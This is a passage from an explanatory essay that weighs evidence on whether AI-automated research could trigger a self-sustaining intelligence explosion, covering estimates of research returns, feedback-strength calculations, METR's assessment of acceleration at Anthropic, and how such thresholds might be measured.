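Research effort is uncertain too. The number of staff at leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The correct average of these growth rates depends on how much each company spends on people, experiments and running its own AI, which companies don't publish.

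The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the returns to research for several other kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* includes an estimate for computer chess and notes that detailed data on software research over time are rare. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, give estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it, and Ho and Whitfill describe the measures of research input and output as very imperfect.

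The formula for r requires a constant rate of software progress. Researchers often have only an average rate over several years, so they assume the rate was constant and can't use the data to test whether it was. Even a perfect estimate of r would describe a period when people did most of the research. That estimate may not apply to AI systems, which might be better than people at finding small improvements and worse at finding new approaches.

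More elaborate models don't remove this uncertainty. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) runs to 40 pages and simulates many random combinations of parameters. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site, complained that its apparent rigour was "quite disproportionate to the solidity of its epistemic justification". The complaint is fair and resembles those made about catastrophe models, but simulating a wide range of inputs at least shows readers that Davidson and Houlden don't know the right values.

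### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use a measure of how much AI now helps with research in place of the assumption that AI does all of it. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score.

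In Epoch's data, each additional ECI point is associated with about 15% more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that making software 15% better also adds one point. If r = 1, that improvement takes 15% more cumulative research effort. A one-point gain in ability therefore offsets the extra effort needed for the next one only if it makes research at least 15% more productive.

To test whether the feedback can sustain itself, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, with its later model Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, nobody had firm evidence that AI sped up engineering work. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point, less than the 15% required.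 The feedback then has 0.56 of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. The next table shows the results for other inputs they mention. A twofold gain is at the top of the range technical workers reported in a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs several of the paper's contributors.

| Yearly software progress | Gain in research productivity | Strength of feedback (needs to exceed 1) |
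|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 2.5 times | 4 times | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

Using a different published figure for software progress is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion. But a fourfold gain is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their labour is only one input to research.

The average over 16 points may also hide a trend. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

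Even then, it might do so only for some abilities. AI systems are best at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and these may be enough to keep the loop going. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes that AI with superhuman ability in every field would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. This is a serious objection to forecasts of sudden change in the wider world, although a system that only improved algorithms might still discover a way of learning that helped with everything else.

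### A threshold that speed doesn't reveal

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from a model that includes delay. Its central quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If a small improvement in AI makes later research 12% more productive, while using up easy discoveries makes it 10% harder, the number is 1.2. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

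The number doesn't depend on the speed of research, because extra staff and computers multiply both effects equally in Burtsev's basic model. A company could therefore progress very quickly while staying below the threshold, or pass it without visibly speeding up. When the number is 1.2, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 20% in each development cycle, so with a new model every six months it would take almost two years to double.

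As the remaining discoveries get harder, the number eventually falls below 1 again, unless a new approach opens up more discoveries. Self-amplification therefore ends by itself, again without hysteresis.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. An investigator who looked at one company could correctly find it below the threshold while the industry was above it.

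### How much of the research AI now does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models also made the ratings. The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster.

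In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reads figures from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that full automation is not close. Anthropic reported no tasks that AI completed with full autonomy. At OpenAI, models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, and the task length at which they reached that rate was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's software tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks of three hours.

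Naam admits the two sets of tasks aren't comparable. People at OpenAI may also have given newer models harder work, which would hold the success rate down even as the models improved. His figures are good evidence that AI still needed frequent help in mid-2026, but weaker evidence that it wasn't getting better at research.

Other measures rose steeply. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. But a 100-fold rise could take that share from 0.01% to 1%, and more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. One reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas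 without finding good ones any more often. If coding takes half the time a researcher needs to test each idea, even instant coding can only double the number of ideas tested.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides the most direct evidence on the speed of research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, including those of unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staff. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

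METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

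The result depends on the method. Lorica notes that estimates from different analyses of the test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own reservations that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

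Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the estimate without that evidence.

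Even if the estimate is right, a doubled rate doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining, because any large increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while. For example, if r = 1, effort triples each year, and AI doubles that effort once without improving afterwards, software progress immediately doubles in speed. A year later, it is only 20% faster than before the doubling, because the extra effort has made the next discoveries harder to find.

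But a single boost is probably not the full explanation at Anthropic. The index also rises with computing power, which has typically grown four- or fivefold a year. If that growth continued, software progress would have had to be about three times as fast for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. A one-off boost could sustain that for a year only if it multiplied research effort by about 15. AI's contribution more likely kept growing during the year, as METR also concluded. That could have happened even with feedback below the threshold, because bigger training runs were also improving the models.

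### The company's own threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a rule in its safety policy, not a point where behaviour changes in kind. It applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic told potential investors it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

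In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Regulators can use this kind of threshold without knowing r.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on the compounding. In the basic model, raising r from 1.1 to 1.2 halves the time to the explosion, and lowering it to 0.9 removes the explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes forecasters moving their predicted dates earlier after METR's report, but warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change those dates dramatically.

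### Arguing from a steady trend

For much of 2026, the public evidence showed fast but fairly steady progress. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Those who expect an explosion can reply that progress would look steady below the threshold and for some time above it.

The reply is logically sound, and the table of R at the start of this section supports it. But the trend would look just as steady if no threshold existed. Users of the cusp could similarly say that a prison's quietness didn't rule out a riot. People know that heated water will boil because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has seen automated research cause an explosion, so the belief in a threshold has to rest on r and the bottlenecks.

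Sceptics have the same difficulty. Naam calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues, published in the same month, implies that 1.8 times would be enough. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises findings by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence for diminishing returns, which both sides accept. Ideas also get harder to find when r = 1.2, in that each equal percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, yet growth still explodes.

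The trend looked steady partly because outsiders could see only the released models. Smith lists the absence of any acceleration among Naam's arguments in September. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this view was defensible from released models alone, apart from a step up at Mythos, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If METR's estimate is correct, forecasters who expected little speed-up were wrong about 2026. Their error would not establish that r is above 1, but it would be a reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend a public trend.

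### The five checks

The loop from better software to faster research is a real mechanism, and the threshold can be derived from it. Zeeman could not do this for the war model. But researchers have to infer r from the history of the same progress they want to predict, whereas an engineer can measure a beam's stiffness before it buckles. The model therefore has the form the first of the five checks requires, but it does not yet give a usable number.

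The threshold model's weakest point is independent measurement. Researchers usually estimate software progress as whatever improvement in AI ability the growth in computing power doesn't explain, so an error in either measurement changes the estimate of r. Estimates of how much AI helps come largely from employees' guesses or from ratings made by AI. METR's data count against an unchanged rate of progress at Anthropic, but a smooth model, with feedback below the threshold and a growing contribution from AI, could fit them as well as an explosive one.

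Changing the ability scale affects the threshold less than it affects the shape of a trend. Nobody knows whether ten ECI points mean the same amount of ability at the bottom of the index as at the top, and a different spacing could turn a straight line into an accelerating curve. The strength of the feedback would stay the same because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, relabelling the scale changes two terms in their formula in opposite ways, leaving the product of those terms unchanged.

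Nobody has yet been able to test another of the model's predictions. Once AI does nearly all the research, with computing power fixed and no bottleneck, five doublings of cumulative effort should double the speed of further doublings if r = 1.2, and halve it if r = 0.8. Waiting for that result would be a risky way to measure r. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could instead give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
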